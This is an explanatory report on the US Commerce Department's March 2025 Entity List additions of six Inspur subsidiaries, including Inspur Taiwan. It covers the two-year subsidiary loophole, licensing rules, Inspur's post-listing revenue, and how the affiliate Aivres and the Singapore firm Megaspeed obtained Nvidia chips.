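# The March 2025 US Entity List additions of Inspur Taiwan and five other Inspur units

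## The Entity List and why Inspur's subsidiaries were outside it until 2025

On 25 March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added six subsidiaries of the Chinese computing conglomerate Inspur Group to its Entity List. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. Companies need a licence to send goods covered by US export rules to the foreign organisations on the list. One of the six subsidiaries, Inspur Taiwan, has its office in New Taipei City; BIS listed the other five under China. BIS said all six had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military use. It had listed the parent company in March 2023. For the next two years, a US chipmaker needed a licence to sell to Inspur Group but could sell many of the same products to its subsidiaries without one.

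### How the Entity List works

The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. An item can be "subject to the EAR", meaning covered by these rules, anywhere in the world. For example, a distributor in Singapore needs a licence to resell an American-made processor to a listed company, just as the manufacturer would.

Hull (2023), who ran BIS as acting under secretary in 2019 and 2020, traced the Entity List back to 1997 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The list then consisted mostly of front companies and people involved in weapons proliferation. In 2019 BIS added Huawei, then the largest telecommunications firm in the world, and by April 2023 Hull counted 631 parties in China on the list.

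The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by Commerce, decides which entities to add to the list. State, Defense and Energy are also members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee adds a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or modify an entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely. BIS may put additions into force without a public comment period, so a company has no formal chance to object beforehand.

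To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's. Hull said the listings are almost always for past conduct. The facts are usually not disclosed, and Hull recalled meetings in which officials could not answer companies' questions because the material came from intelligence or law enforcement. BIS gave its conclusions in its two notices about Inspur companies but described no particular shipment, date or machine.

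A supplier needs a licence whenever a listed organisation is a party to the transaction, whether as buyer, intermediate consignee (such as a forwarding agent), final recipient or end-user. Most licence exceptions do not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its *Entity List FAQs* (2025) that some entries cover every item subject to the EAR and others only some of them. Each entry also has its own review policy, most commonly a "presumption of denial", under which an applicant should expect a refusal. A supplier that ships without a licence faces a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can bar it from exporting.

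### Inspur and its American suppliers

Inspur began as a state-owned electronics factory, and its transistors went into China's first satellite in 1970. It now makes data-centre servers and sells storage, cloud and AI products. When BIS listed the group, the market researcher IDC ranked it third among the world's server suppliers, based on figures for the third quarter of 2022, according to Freifeld and Nellis's (2023) Reuters report, *Nvidia, AMD grapple with latest U.S. curbs on China's Inspur*. DIGITIMES, which covers the Asian electronics trade, put Inspur's 2022 shipments of server motherboards at 1.12 million. Chinese analysts credited Inspur with more than half of the domestic AI server market, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*.

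Inspur builds machines around processors from Intel, Nvidia and AMD instead of designing its own. This made it an important customer of all three and dependent on them. Microsoft invested $20 million in the company in 2005, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur*, and IBM and Cisco both set up joint ventures with it in China. Bloomberg reported, in a story that the Taipei Times carried in March 2023, that foreign companies found such ties attractive because a Chinese partner helped their products through local approvals and security checks.

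The same report outlined the corporate structure. Inspur Group directly held shares in about 30 firms, in businesses as varied as cloud computing, financial services and air transport, and some of those firms had dozens of units of their own. The Cisco venture sat under three layers of companies. Much of the server business belonged to Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co. (Inspur Electronic), a separately listed subsidiary with nearly $10 billion of sales in 2021. Inspur Group holds only about a third of it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Law in Action's *The Cat-and-Mouse Game*.

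US officials had connected Inspur with the Chinese military well before 2023. On 24 June 2020, the Defense Department sent Senator Tom Cotton a list of twenty "Communist Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States, according to the law firm Steptoe's *US Department of Defense Publishes List of Communist Chinese Military Companies*. The list included Inspur Group. Under the statute, a company could be designated if it appeared in certain Defense Intelligence Agency publications or their updates. It could also be designated on other grounds, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Pentagon Identifies 20 'Communist Chinese Military Companies'* summarizes as including ownership or control by the People's Liberation Army. Bloomberg later reported that the Defense Department had said the Chinese military controlled Inspur, but the department's *Qualifying Entities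 Prepared in Response to Section 1237* (2020) lists only the companies' names, without evidence or the grounds for each designation.

According to a later note on the published copy, the Secretary of Defense removed these companies from that list as of 3 June 2021. The removal covered every company in the document, including Huawei, so it is hard to read as a judgment on Inspur in particular. The designation had not put Inspur on the Entity List; that happened almost three years after the designation.

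### The listing of March 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Inspur Group to the Entity List with effect from 2 March 2023. Its notice, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), covers 37 organisations, from suppliers of Burma's military government to traders dealing with Pakistan's missile programme. The notice groups Inspur with five others, including the chip designer Loongson, the AI company 4Paradigm and a national research centre for parallel computing. BIS listed all six on the ground that they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation. It did not specify what Inspur had bought or for whom.

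Inspur Group's entry requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. It also carries footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with US technology. Because "all items" includes ordinary parts as well as advanced ones, suppliers would now need licences for memory modules, disk drives, network controllers, software and perhaps power supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Blacklists Chinese Tech Firms Loongson and Inspur*.

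All of this applied only to Inspur Group Co., Ltd., which the entry lists with the aliases "Inspur Group" and "IGL" and a single address, 1036 Langchao Road in Jinan. The entry does not mention Inspur Electronic or any other subsidiary.

BIS covered some other organizations more broadly. When it listed Huawei in 2019, it named more than 60 affiliates along with the parent. In the same notice that added Inspur, it listed three companies of the genetics group BGI, each under its own name, and gave Tianjin University thirteen additional aliases and thirteen additional addresses. BIS has not said whether Inspur's short entry was an oversight or a decision.

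### Why the subsidiaries stayed free to buy

At that time, an Entity List entry applied only to the legal entity it named. In guidance to exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated a listed organisation's subsidiaries, parents and sister companies as "legally distinct" from it, so the licence requirement did not automatically apply to them. When the Bureau (2025) replaced this approach with its Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones, it confirmed that it had used the "legally distinct" standard until then.

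Suppose a US company sold processors to Inspur Electronic in April 2023. If Inspur Electronic bought them for its own servers and Inspur Group was not a buyer, recipient or end-user, the parent's listing created no licence requirement. If the processors were destined for Inspur Group, the sale needed a licence even if the invoice named only Inspur Electronic. A subsidiary that acted as an agent, front or shell for its parent was probably itself breaking the law.

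BIS "encouraged" sellers who knew they were dealing with an affiliate to take extra care to ensure that the goods would not end up with the listed company and that the affiliate was a separate legal entity, not a branch or operating division. A seller in doubt could ask BIS for an advisory opinion. This was advice, but ignoring it was risky, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller may not consciously disregard the facts. A Commerce spokesperson told Freifeld and Nellis that shipments to related entities were a "red flag" because of the risk of diversion.

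Inspur Electronic was a difficult customer on these points because it shared a corporate address with its blacklisted parent. On 6 March, four days after the listing took effect, it proposed changing that address but did not specify a new one. Hull treated the reported move as an example of how easily a company can get around a list of names and addresses. The company may have had a more innocent reason, such as reassuring suppliers' compliance departments. Either way, a new address would remove a warning sign without changing the ownership.

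Suppliers were unsure what to do. AMD said it was seeking clarification. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company would follow the controls closely and would "probably be working with other partners", but did not say whether shipments to the subsidiaries had stopped. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who advises chip companies on export rules, said many clients had paused theirs, but industry sources told DIGITIMES that current shipments were normal. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article on the loophole. According to an unsigned summary of it on 6do.world, which is weak evidence of actual shipments, some US firms planned to keep supplying the subsidiaries unless Commerce told them otherwise.

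Other export controls still applied to Inspur's unlisted subsidiaries, which narrowed the gap. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of high-end AI chips and items for supercomputers, whether or not the buyer was on the Entity List. A separate 2020 rule required licences for a range of goods going to Chinese military users, listed or not. Outside those limits, the subsidiaries could still buy a wide range of goods without a licence: less advanced processors, memory and the other components that go into any server.

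### Two years without a correction

Commerce knew about the problem within days, and on 7 March 2023 its spokesperson told Reuters that the department was reviewing Inspur Group's entry and would "update it as appropriate". In the Bloomberg report, unnamed people familiar with the matter said that White House and Commerce officials were working to close the gap and that revised rules might take several weeks.

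Commerce did not correct the omission in 2023, and members of Congress began pressing it to do so. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her to add the subsidiaries to the list. By October, Gallagher (2023) was accusing Commerce, in *Chairman Gallagher Calls for Export Controls*, of having "facilitated" exports of US technology to Inspur. Two months later, Raimondo asked for more money for BIS. In a statement that the House committee published as *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls* (2023), Gallagher and two other senior Republicans replied that listing Inspur's subsidiaries was a matter of "political will", not funds.

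That is the only explanation for the delay offered publicly at the time, and it came from the administration's opponents during a budget dispute. It may be right, but none of the three was giving an insider's account of the committee's deliberations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never gave a reason. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the notice that finally named the six units, refers to the parent's listing but does not mention the two years between. Sinocism's *US closes some tech export control*, an issue of a newsletter on China, called the gap a known loophole and said it was "a question worth asking" why Raimondo's department had refused to close it.

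Procedure does not seem to have been much of an obstacle. Adding the subsidiaries as aliases to Inspur Group's entry would have meant modifying it, which takes a unanimous vote, but the committee could give each subsidiary its own entry by a simple majority, as it did in 2025. A new administration was in office by then, but the general rule had not changed. In April 2025 Landon Heid, a nominee for a BIS post, was still telling senators that a company's subsidiaries did not join it on the list automatically, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). A 50 per cent ownership test might not have solved the problem in Inspur's case anyway, because the parent held only about a third of Inspur Electronic, the main server company. That stake alone would not have met the test, so BIS would still have had to name the company.

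It is not publicly known how much the subsidiaries bought from American companies in those two years. On the day BIS listed them, Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters and AMD did not immediately reply. Reuters could not determine whether either company had still been doing business with the subsidiaries (*US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*).

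## Which units were named, on what grounds, and what the listing forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced two rules on 25 March 2025. The shorter one, which included the Inspur units, took effect that day and added 12 organisations to the Entity List for work on AI or supercomputers, 11 under China and one, Inspur Taiwan, under Taiwan. The other rule, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), followed on 28 March with 70 entries: 42 under China, 19 under Pakistan, four under the United Arab Emirates, three under South Africa and two under Iran.

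### Why BIS counted 80

The two rules contain 12 and 70 entries, or 82 in total, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for both, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), gives the total as 80. BIS did not explain the figure. The difference is probably because Mohammad Reza Rajabi and his firm, Silk Road Trading, are each listed under both China and Iran. Counting each of them once leaves 68 names in the longer rule, which is the number in the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *The Trump Administration Targets China, Iran and Pakistan* (2025). Another law firm, Thompson Hine, wrote "over 80". Caixin Global's *U.S. Adds Dozens More Chinese Firms to Trade Blacklist* (2025) gives a figure of 54 Chinese organisations, which matches the 53 entries under China plus the one in Taiwan.

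The press release's headline mentions only AI and advanced computing, so a reader could easily think that BIS had listed all 80 over AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule amending the Export Administration Regulations*, an entry in a policy tracker, even attaches the AI label to the 70-entry rule, which has little to do with AI. BIS's own breakdown is as follows:

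| Reason | Organisations |
|---|---|
| China's military modernisation, including hypersonic weapons | 27 |
| Nuclear activities outside international safeguards, in Pakistan | 13 |
| AI, supercomputers and AI chips | 12 |
| Links to the Test Flying Academy of South Africa and the training of Chinese forces | 10 |
| Ballistic missiles | 7 |
| Quantum technology | 7 |
| Sales connected with Huawei and other listed companies | 2 |
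| Drones and defence goods for Iran | 2 |

The headline describes only 19 of the 80 entities, even if quantum technology counts as advanced computing. Of the 12 entities in the computing rule, BIS accused only two of developing AI models.

### The six Inspur units

In its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave each Inspur unit its own entry, with aliases and addresses.

| Unit | Location | Some of its aliases |
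|---|---|---|
| Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., Ltd. | Jinan, with other addresses in Hong Kong, Wuhan, Suzhou and Shenzhen | IEIT Systems Co. Ltd.; Inspur Information; IEII |
| Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry Co., Ltd. | Beijing | Inspur Beijing Company; Langchao Beijing Electronic Information Co., Ltd. |
| Inspur Software Co., Ltd. | Jinan and Tai'an | Wave Software; Shandong Langchao Cheeloosoft Co., Ltd. |
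| Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd. | Hong Kong | Inspur Information HK International Limited |
| Inspur (HK) Electronics Co., Ltd. | Hong Kong | Inspur (Hong Kong) Electronics |
| Inspur Taiwan | Banqiao, New Taipei City | Digital Cloud Ltd.; Number Media Ltd.; Inspur Taiwan R&D Center |

Three of the six units are outside mainland China. They are Inspur Taiwan and two Hong Kong companies, which BIS lists under China. Both Hong Kong companies are on the 30th floor of the same building in Kowloon Bay. The entry for Inspur Electronic has eight aliases and 19 addresses, including a mirror factory in Tuen Mun. Several of the aliases look like different renderings of one Chinese name rather than separate businesses. The entry also gives the number 1036 on Langchao Road, Inspur Road and Wave Road, presumably three versions of one address, since "Langchao" is Inspur's Chinese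 name and means "wave".

That was the only address in the parent's 2023 entry. In the week the listing took effect, Inspur Electronic had proposed moving its own registered address. By April 2026 it gave its office as 801 Caoshanling South Road, also in Jinan, according to its annual results summary, published under its Chinese short name (浪潮信息, 2026). The move did not help it avoid the new listing, because BIS had put both addresses in the entry.

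Inspur Taiwan's entry is much shorter, with a single address at 16 Xinzhan Road. It lists three aliases, two of which do not contain the word "Inspur", so a distributor who searched a customer list for that word would miss Digital Cloud Ltd. BIS did not say whether the aliases are former names, trading names or separately registered companies.

### The other six organisations

BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute also known as Zhiyuan, together with Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, which has an address on the same floor of the same building. According to the notice, the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, and had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation.

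The remaining four are Nettrix, Henan Dingxin, Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics. BIS linked all four to Sugon, a supercomputer maker it had listed in 2019. It said they had given Sugon significant manufacturing capabilities and were involved in China's exascale supercomputers, which perform 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second. Winston & Strawn's *五家超级计算机领域的中国企业/机构被美国列入实体名单* (2019), a law firm's alert on Sugon's listing, connects computing on this scale with work on nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence.

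### What BIS alleged

BIS listed all six Inspur units on one ground, that they had helped Inspur build supercomputers for military users, chiefly by buying or trying to buy American items for Chinese government or military projects.

The stated grounds are broad. They cover attempted purchases as well as completed ones, so a unit could be listed without ever having obtained anything. They also mention government projects, which makes the military charge less clear, since a government can order a supercomputer for weather forecasting.

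The notice contains no transaction, item, date or customer, and no finding about any individual unit. It does not show whether Inspur Taiwan bought processors, designed hardware or passed on orders for others. It also does not explain what Inspur Software, which by its name sells software, contributed to building supercomputers. The wording suggests that at least some of the units were purchasing channels, and the Hong Kong and Taiwan offices are the obvious candidates. This is an inference, however, and BIS did not single them out.

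BIS was more specific about some of the other organisations it listed that week. In the 70-entry rule, it wrote that two companies called Scikro had a history of supplying dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum systems, to listed and defence-related Chinese organisations. For the Sugon group, it named both the customer and the kind of help. These notices can therefore include more detail than BIS gave about Inspur. BIS may have been protecting intelligence sources, or it may have had less to tell, and the notice is equally consistent with both explanations.

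### What suppliers may no longer do

Since 25 March 2025, anyone sending an item subject to the EAR to one of the six units has needed a BIS licence. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from a third country and transfers within one country, so a supplier in Taipei needs a licence to deliver such an item to the listed unit in Banqiao.

BIS reviews licence applications for the six Inspur units and the four Sugon-linked firms under a policy of denial, which means it refuses them. The two AI organisations face a presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to rebut. Inspur Group's 2023 entry also has a presumption of denial, so on paper BIS put the subsidiaries under a stricter rule than their parent. It did not give a reason, and the difference may matter little in practice if BIS would refuse most applications for either.

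A listing is still narrower than a ban on doing business. In *企业应对美国日益扩容实体清单的基础指南（一）*, a guide for Chinese companies on a Shanghai government website, 何 stresses that suppliers need a licence only for items subject to the EAR. 何 had seen some firms ignore the controls and suffer for it, and others unnecessarily cut off all trade with listed customers. Winston & Strawn explained in 2019 that the EAR cover American goods, foreign-made goods with a large share of American content, and certain foreign-made "direct products" of American technology or software.

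Footnote 4 widens the second of these categories. All 12 organisations in the computing rule have this mark, which brings in section 734.9(e)(2) of the EAR. Under that section, a product made outside the United States becomes subject to the EAR if it passes two tests:

- **Product:** The item is a direct product of specified American technology or software, mostly for electronics, computing and telecommunications. It also passes if it comes from a plant where the plant itself, or a major component of it such as an essential production machine, is a direct product of such technology.
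- **End-user:** The supplier knows that a footnote 4 organisation is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into a part, component or piece of equipment that such an organisation makes, buys or orders. It also passes if the supplier knows that the item will help to produce or develop such equipment.

A product can qualify even if it contains no American parts. A chip, for example, can qualify because of the software used to design it or the machines used to make it.

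BIS allowed a grace period for goods in transit. If a shipment had not needed a licence before and was already aboard a carrier en route to the port of export on 25 March, under an actual order, the supplier could complete delivery without a licence until 24 April. Goods still in the warehouse did not qualify, even under a signed contract.

### An order from Banqiao

Suppose Digital Cloud Ltd. orders 200 ordinary US-made server processors from an American manufacturer. The processors are well below the performance at which AI chip controls begin. On 24 March 2025 the manufacturer could probably have shipped them without a licence if Inspur Group was not the real customer and the processors were not for a restricted military or supercomputing use. On 25 March it needed a licence that BIS would refuse, because Digital Cloud is listed as an alias in Inspur Taiwan's entry. Buying through a Taiwanese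 distributor would not avoid the licence requirement, since the processors remain subject to the EAR after they arrive in Taiwan.

Suppose that Digital Cloud orders a server board from a factory a few kilometres away. The board has no American parts and will never leave Taiwan. The factory knows who the customer is, so the order meets the rule's end-user condition. Whether the factory needs a US licence then depends on how the board and its chips were made. If the factory used one of the specified kinds of American technology, or relied on essential equipment derived from it, the board is subject to the EAR and the factory needs a licence even to deliver it within Taiwan. If it used neither, and no other part of the EAR applies, it doesn't need a US licence. Few electronics makers could be confident that they had used neither without asking their own suppliers.

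A components maker that sells to the board factory may also need a licence if it knows that its parts will go into a board for Digital Cloud.

The listing changed less for the most advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, US rules had required a licence to send such chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself was in Taiwan. That requirement would already have applied to Inspur Taiwan, a subsidiary of a group in Jinan. But those rules depend on the chip's performance and the buyer's parentage, so they did not cover ordinary processors, memory or network cards. The listing covers these too, and a seller who finds the company's name on it no longer has to work out who owns it.

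### Objections from Beijing

The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the export controls an abuse meant to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises" and a serious violation of international law, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Nukta's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export restrictions list* reports that the ministry also promised countermeasures. The Commerce Ministry warned of disruption to global industry and supply chains, according to Asia News Network's *US blacklisting of more Chinese firms threatens global supply chains* (2025).

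These objections are to the policy, and they could all be correct even if every Inspur unit had done exactly what BIS alleged. In the reported comments, neither ministry discussed who Inspur's supercomputer customers were.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did dispute the facts. It said it was shocked that BIS had listed "a private non-profit scientific research institution", called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", and asked for its withdrawal. Its non-profit status is a weak defence, because the Entity List covers research institutions as well as businesses. Its claim that the decision had no factual basis is more serious, since BIS may list an organisation only on "specific and articulable facts". But BIS did not publish the facts, and the academy cannot easily rebut evidence it has not seen. Outsiders have no good way to tell which side is right, though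 the low standard of proof favours BIS.

Inspur Group did not immediately respond to Reuters on the day of the announcement. Inspur Electronic's summary of its 2025 results, published more than a year later, does not comment directly on the listing, and the company entered "none" under "important matters". Little can be concluded from this, because the summary is condensed and the company refers investors to the full annual report for a complete picture.

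### Inspur Electronic's sales after the listing

Inspur Electronic, a server maker that depends on American processors, increased its revenue by 43 per cent in 2025, to 164.8 billion yuan, despite BIS cutting off its access to them. Net profit rose by only 5 per cent, to 2.4 billion yuan.

The annual figure flatters the period after the listing. According to 浪潮信息's *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), revenue rose by 165 per cent in the first quarter, which ended six days after BIS acted. Over the other three quarters together, growth was about 21 per cent. The quarterly figures, in billions of yuan, have moved around a good deal since:

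| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 46.9 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 44.1 |
| 2026 | 35.5 | 48.9 | 45.0 | – |
| Change on the year | −24% | +47% | +11% | – |

Inspur Information's revenue rose by 7 per cent to 129.3 billion yuan over the first nine months of 2026, and its net profit rose by 165 per cent to 3.9 billion yuan, according to the Chinese business newspaper article *未延续第二季度599%增速！服务器龙头浪潮信息Q3净利同比增43%，单季营收、净利环比也下滑* (文, 2026).

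These figures do not establish what effect the listing had. The drop of nearly 30 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2025 could mean that the company was losing suppliers, or that customers had rushed to buy before expected restrictions and then paused. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was lower than a year earlier, which 陈 and 刘 (2025), in the broker's note *存货和合同负债彰显下游高景气*, blamed mainly on the affair over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If they were right, servers with an American chip still mattered to Inspur Electronic's sales months after BIS had adopted a policy of refusing it such chips. The company may have been using old stock, or its customers may have bought the chips themselves, but the sales figures do not show which.

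The later growth has other explanations too. Inspur Electronic credited strong demand for AI servers (黄, 2026, *AI服务器龙头浪潮信息，前三季度净利预增超1.5倍*), and that demand could have hidden a substantial loss of supply. Prices also distort the figures, because more expensive components can raise a server maker's revenue even when it ships no more machines. 中财网's *浪潮信息Q3利润环比下滑但盈利质量跃升* (2026), a financial portal's digest of brokers' notes, attributes part of the second-quarter profit to components that the company had stockpiled before prices rose. It puts inventory at 118.7 billion yuan by the end of September, double the earlier level.

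A breakdown of the processors in those servers by maker and date of purchase would help, but revenue figures don't provide one. In April 2026 the company's board asked shareholders to approve up to $3 billion of currency and interest-rate derivatives at any one time, mainly to fix the cost of purchases and borrowing in foreign currencies. This hints that the company still expected to buy heavily abroad, but the proposal does not identify the suppliers, and the money could be for Korean memory as easily as for American processors.

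## How Inspur's units outside mainland China obtained US technology

Most public information about how Inspur's foreign units bought American technology concerns Aivres, a California server company that BIS left out of its March 2025 notice. Much less is known about Inspur Taiwan and two Hong Kong companies, the three units outside mainland China that the notice named.

### Buying through a subsidiary

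A company on the Entity List could get American goods through a subsidiary abroad in four steps:

1. A unit that is not on the list places an order in its own name.
2. The seller checks the name and delivery address, sees a local company and, if the goods are ordinary ones, ships them without a licence.
3. The unit takes delivery, or has the goods sent to a factory that builds servers for it.
4. The unit passes the goods to the rest of the group or its customers, or keeps them where they are and lets others use them over the internet.

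The first three steps are normal trade. Whether the sale was legal usually depends on the fourth step and what the buyer and seller knew about it in advance. If Inspur Taiwan had told a seller before March 2025 that ordinary processors would stay in Taiwan, while planning to send them to Inspur Group in Jinan, that would have been diversion. The invoice could look the same as one for a lawful purchase, so a purchase record alone rarely proves diversion.

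Chinese companies can also benefit from the chips without bringing them into China. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China, to a data centre in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using them remotely. Nvidia had first sold the chips to Aivres, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

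BIS restricted such arrangements on 19 November 2026, when it began requiring a licence for advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for customers headquartered in the US. The Aivres sales that reporters have documented came before this rule, so their legality does not depend on it.

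### Was Inspur Taiwan a supply route?

Some of the Inspur subsidiaries "were used to bypass the U.S. sanctions" on their parent, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The article also says BIS alleged that Inspur had obtained restricted hardware illegally. Both statements go further than BIS's notice, which accused the six units only as a group, and of trying to buy US technology as well as buying it. "Bypass" is also ambiguous, because the subsidiaries could legally make many purchases before March 2025.

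Tom's Hardware also mentions a lawsuit in which Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a rival server maker, accused Inspur Group of infringing its patents and violating US sanctions. The accusation is against the group and adds little about Inspur Taiwan's office in Banqiao.

The notice's wording and the aliases without the Inspur name still give some reason to suspect that Inspur Taiwan was a purchasing channel. Taiwan is also a convenient place to buy server parts because many of their makers are there. But the same facts fit an engineering office. Another of the unit's aliases is Inspur Taiwan R&D Center, and a Chinese server maker could well want engineers close to its suppliers. The unit could have been both, for example by ordering sample parts for its designs and then arranging larger purchases for the group.

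This evidence makes it plausible that Inspur Taiwan bought American parts for the group, but does not establish it. The claim that it smuggled them has even less support, because smuggling would involve hiding where the parts were going, and BIS published no evidence that Inspur Taiwan did so.

Neither the notice nor Tom's Hardware's account gives the unit's direct owner, staff size, research projects or purchases. A company register could help identify the owner, but only orders, customs declarations and delivery records would show a supply route.

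The notice is no more informative about the two Hong Kong companies. Mainland manufacturers often deal with foreign suppliers through a Hong Kong office, so these companies may have handled orders or payments. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the companies would not have helped Inspur avoid controls based on the destination country.

### Aivres

Aivres was called Inspur Systems until 2023. It changed its name about two months after BIS listed Inspur Group, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Law in Action. The *New York Times* later found that the company had kept the same offices and workforce, according to Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). The new name made no legal difference, because Inspur Group's listing had not covered Inspur Systems, but it removed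 an obvious warning sign for customers and suppliers.

The Law in Action excerpt also wrongly puts Aivres among the companies that BIS listed in March 2025. Aivres is not one of the six Inspur units in the notice. The mistake may come from how the excerpt was shortened, because an ellipsis appears just before the words about Aivres. Asia Times confirmed in September 2026 that Aivres was still not on the list.

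The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not explained why it left Aivres off the list. One possible reason is that Aivres is an American company, at least by location, and the 2018 export control law provides for a list of "foreign persons", according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

In September 2026, the *New York Times* published an investigation of Aivres based on thousands of shipment records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and on visits to sites in China, Southeast Asia and California. The reporters found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to Liberty Times' *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026). More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips and similar equipment. The buyers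 included Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud services to the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

These figures cover exports to Southeast Asia, not arrivals in China. Prokerala, however, describes the whole $5.6 billion as supplied to China and says the goods were diverted there from Southeast Asia. Asia Times says the servers "ultimately served Chinese customers", which could mean that the servers stayed in Malaysia and the customers used them remotely.

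It is also unclear whether Aivres broke any law. US law bars companies anywhere from buying restricted American products on behalf of a blacklisted company, so the answer depends largely on whether Aivres was buying for its own business or for Inspur. The *Times* wrote that Aivres appeared to be taking advantage of several loopholes. Four officials told the paper that federal officials had begun looking into the company, but the inquiry's status was unclear. Inspur and Aivres did not reply to the paper's questions.

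Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, said that the company did not support diversion, and that it sold to well-known partners and worked with them to ensure that all sales complied with US export controls. Nvidia had ranked Aivres as an "elite" partner, and in May 2026 it named Aivres among more than 20 companies that were putting servers with Nvidia's next generation of AI technology into full production, according to Liberty Times.

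On 25 November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California, Aivres and RiCloud AI. RiCloud AI belongs to a Shenzhen company and has no reported connection with Inspur. CBS described the ownership as giving China "potential access" to Nvidia's best technology, which is a claim about risk rather than about any particular shipment.

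Less than a week later, Nvidia had changed its position. It did not intend to supply Aivres, a spokesperson said, and was still finishing its checks on the server maker, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Nvidia had also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026).

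### Megaspeed's orders

The Reuters report was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Reuters reviewed 110 entries in Megaspeed's internal records from 2024 and 2025, totaling about $13.3 billion. That figure includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure completed sales.

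The records list several large orders that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed with Aivres. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) itemises them. The last column is the value divided by the number of units.

| Equipment ordered from Aivres | Value | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 249 computing modules with GB300 Blackwell chips | $804 million | $3.2 million |
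| Additional components for those modules | $136 million | – |
| 2,362 servers with H100 chips | $578 million | $245,000 |
| 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million | $243,000 |
| 1,088 servers with H100 chips | $265 million | $244,000 |
| 818 servers with H200 chips | about $199 million | $243,000 |

These orders total about $2.5 billion. Adding them to the $5.6 billion in the *New York Times* report would probably count some machines twice, because the two sets of records cover some of the same period. The Blackwell "modules" were presumably whole racks of processors, since each cost more than $3 million.

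Speedmatrix ordered them in July 2025, four months after BIS listed Inspur Electronic, which owns Aivres. Nvidia had just stopped selling to Megaspeed, a decision it says it made in June 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). If Aivres filled the order, Megaspeed was still getting Nvidia's best chips through a server maker after Nvidia stopped supplying it directly.

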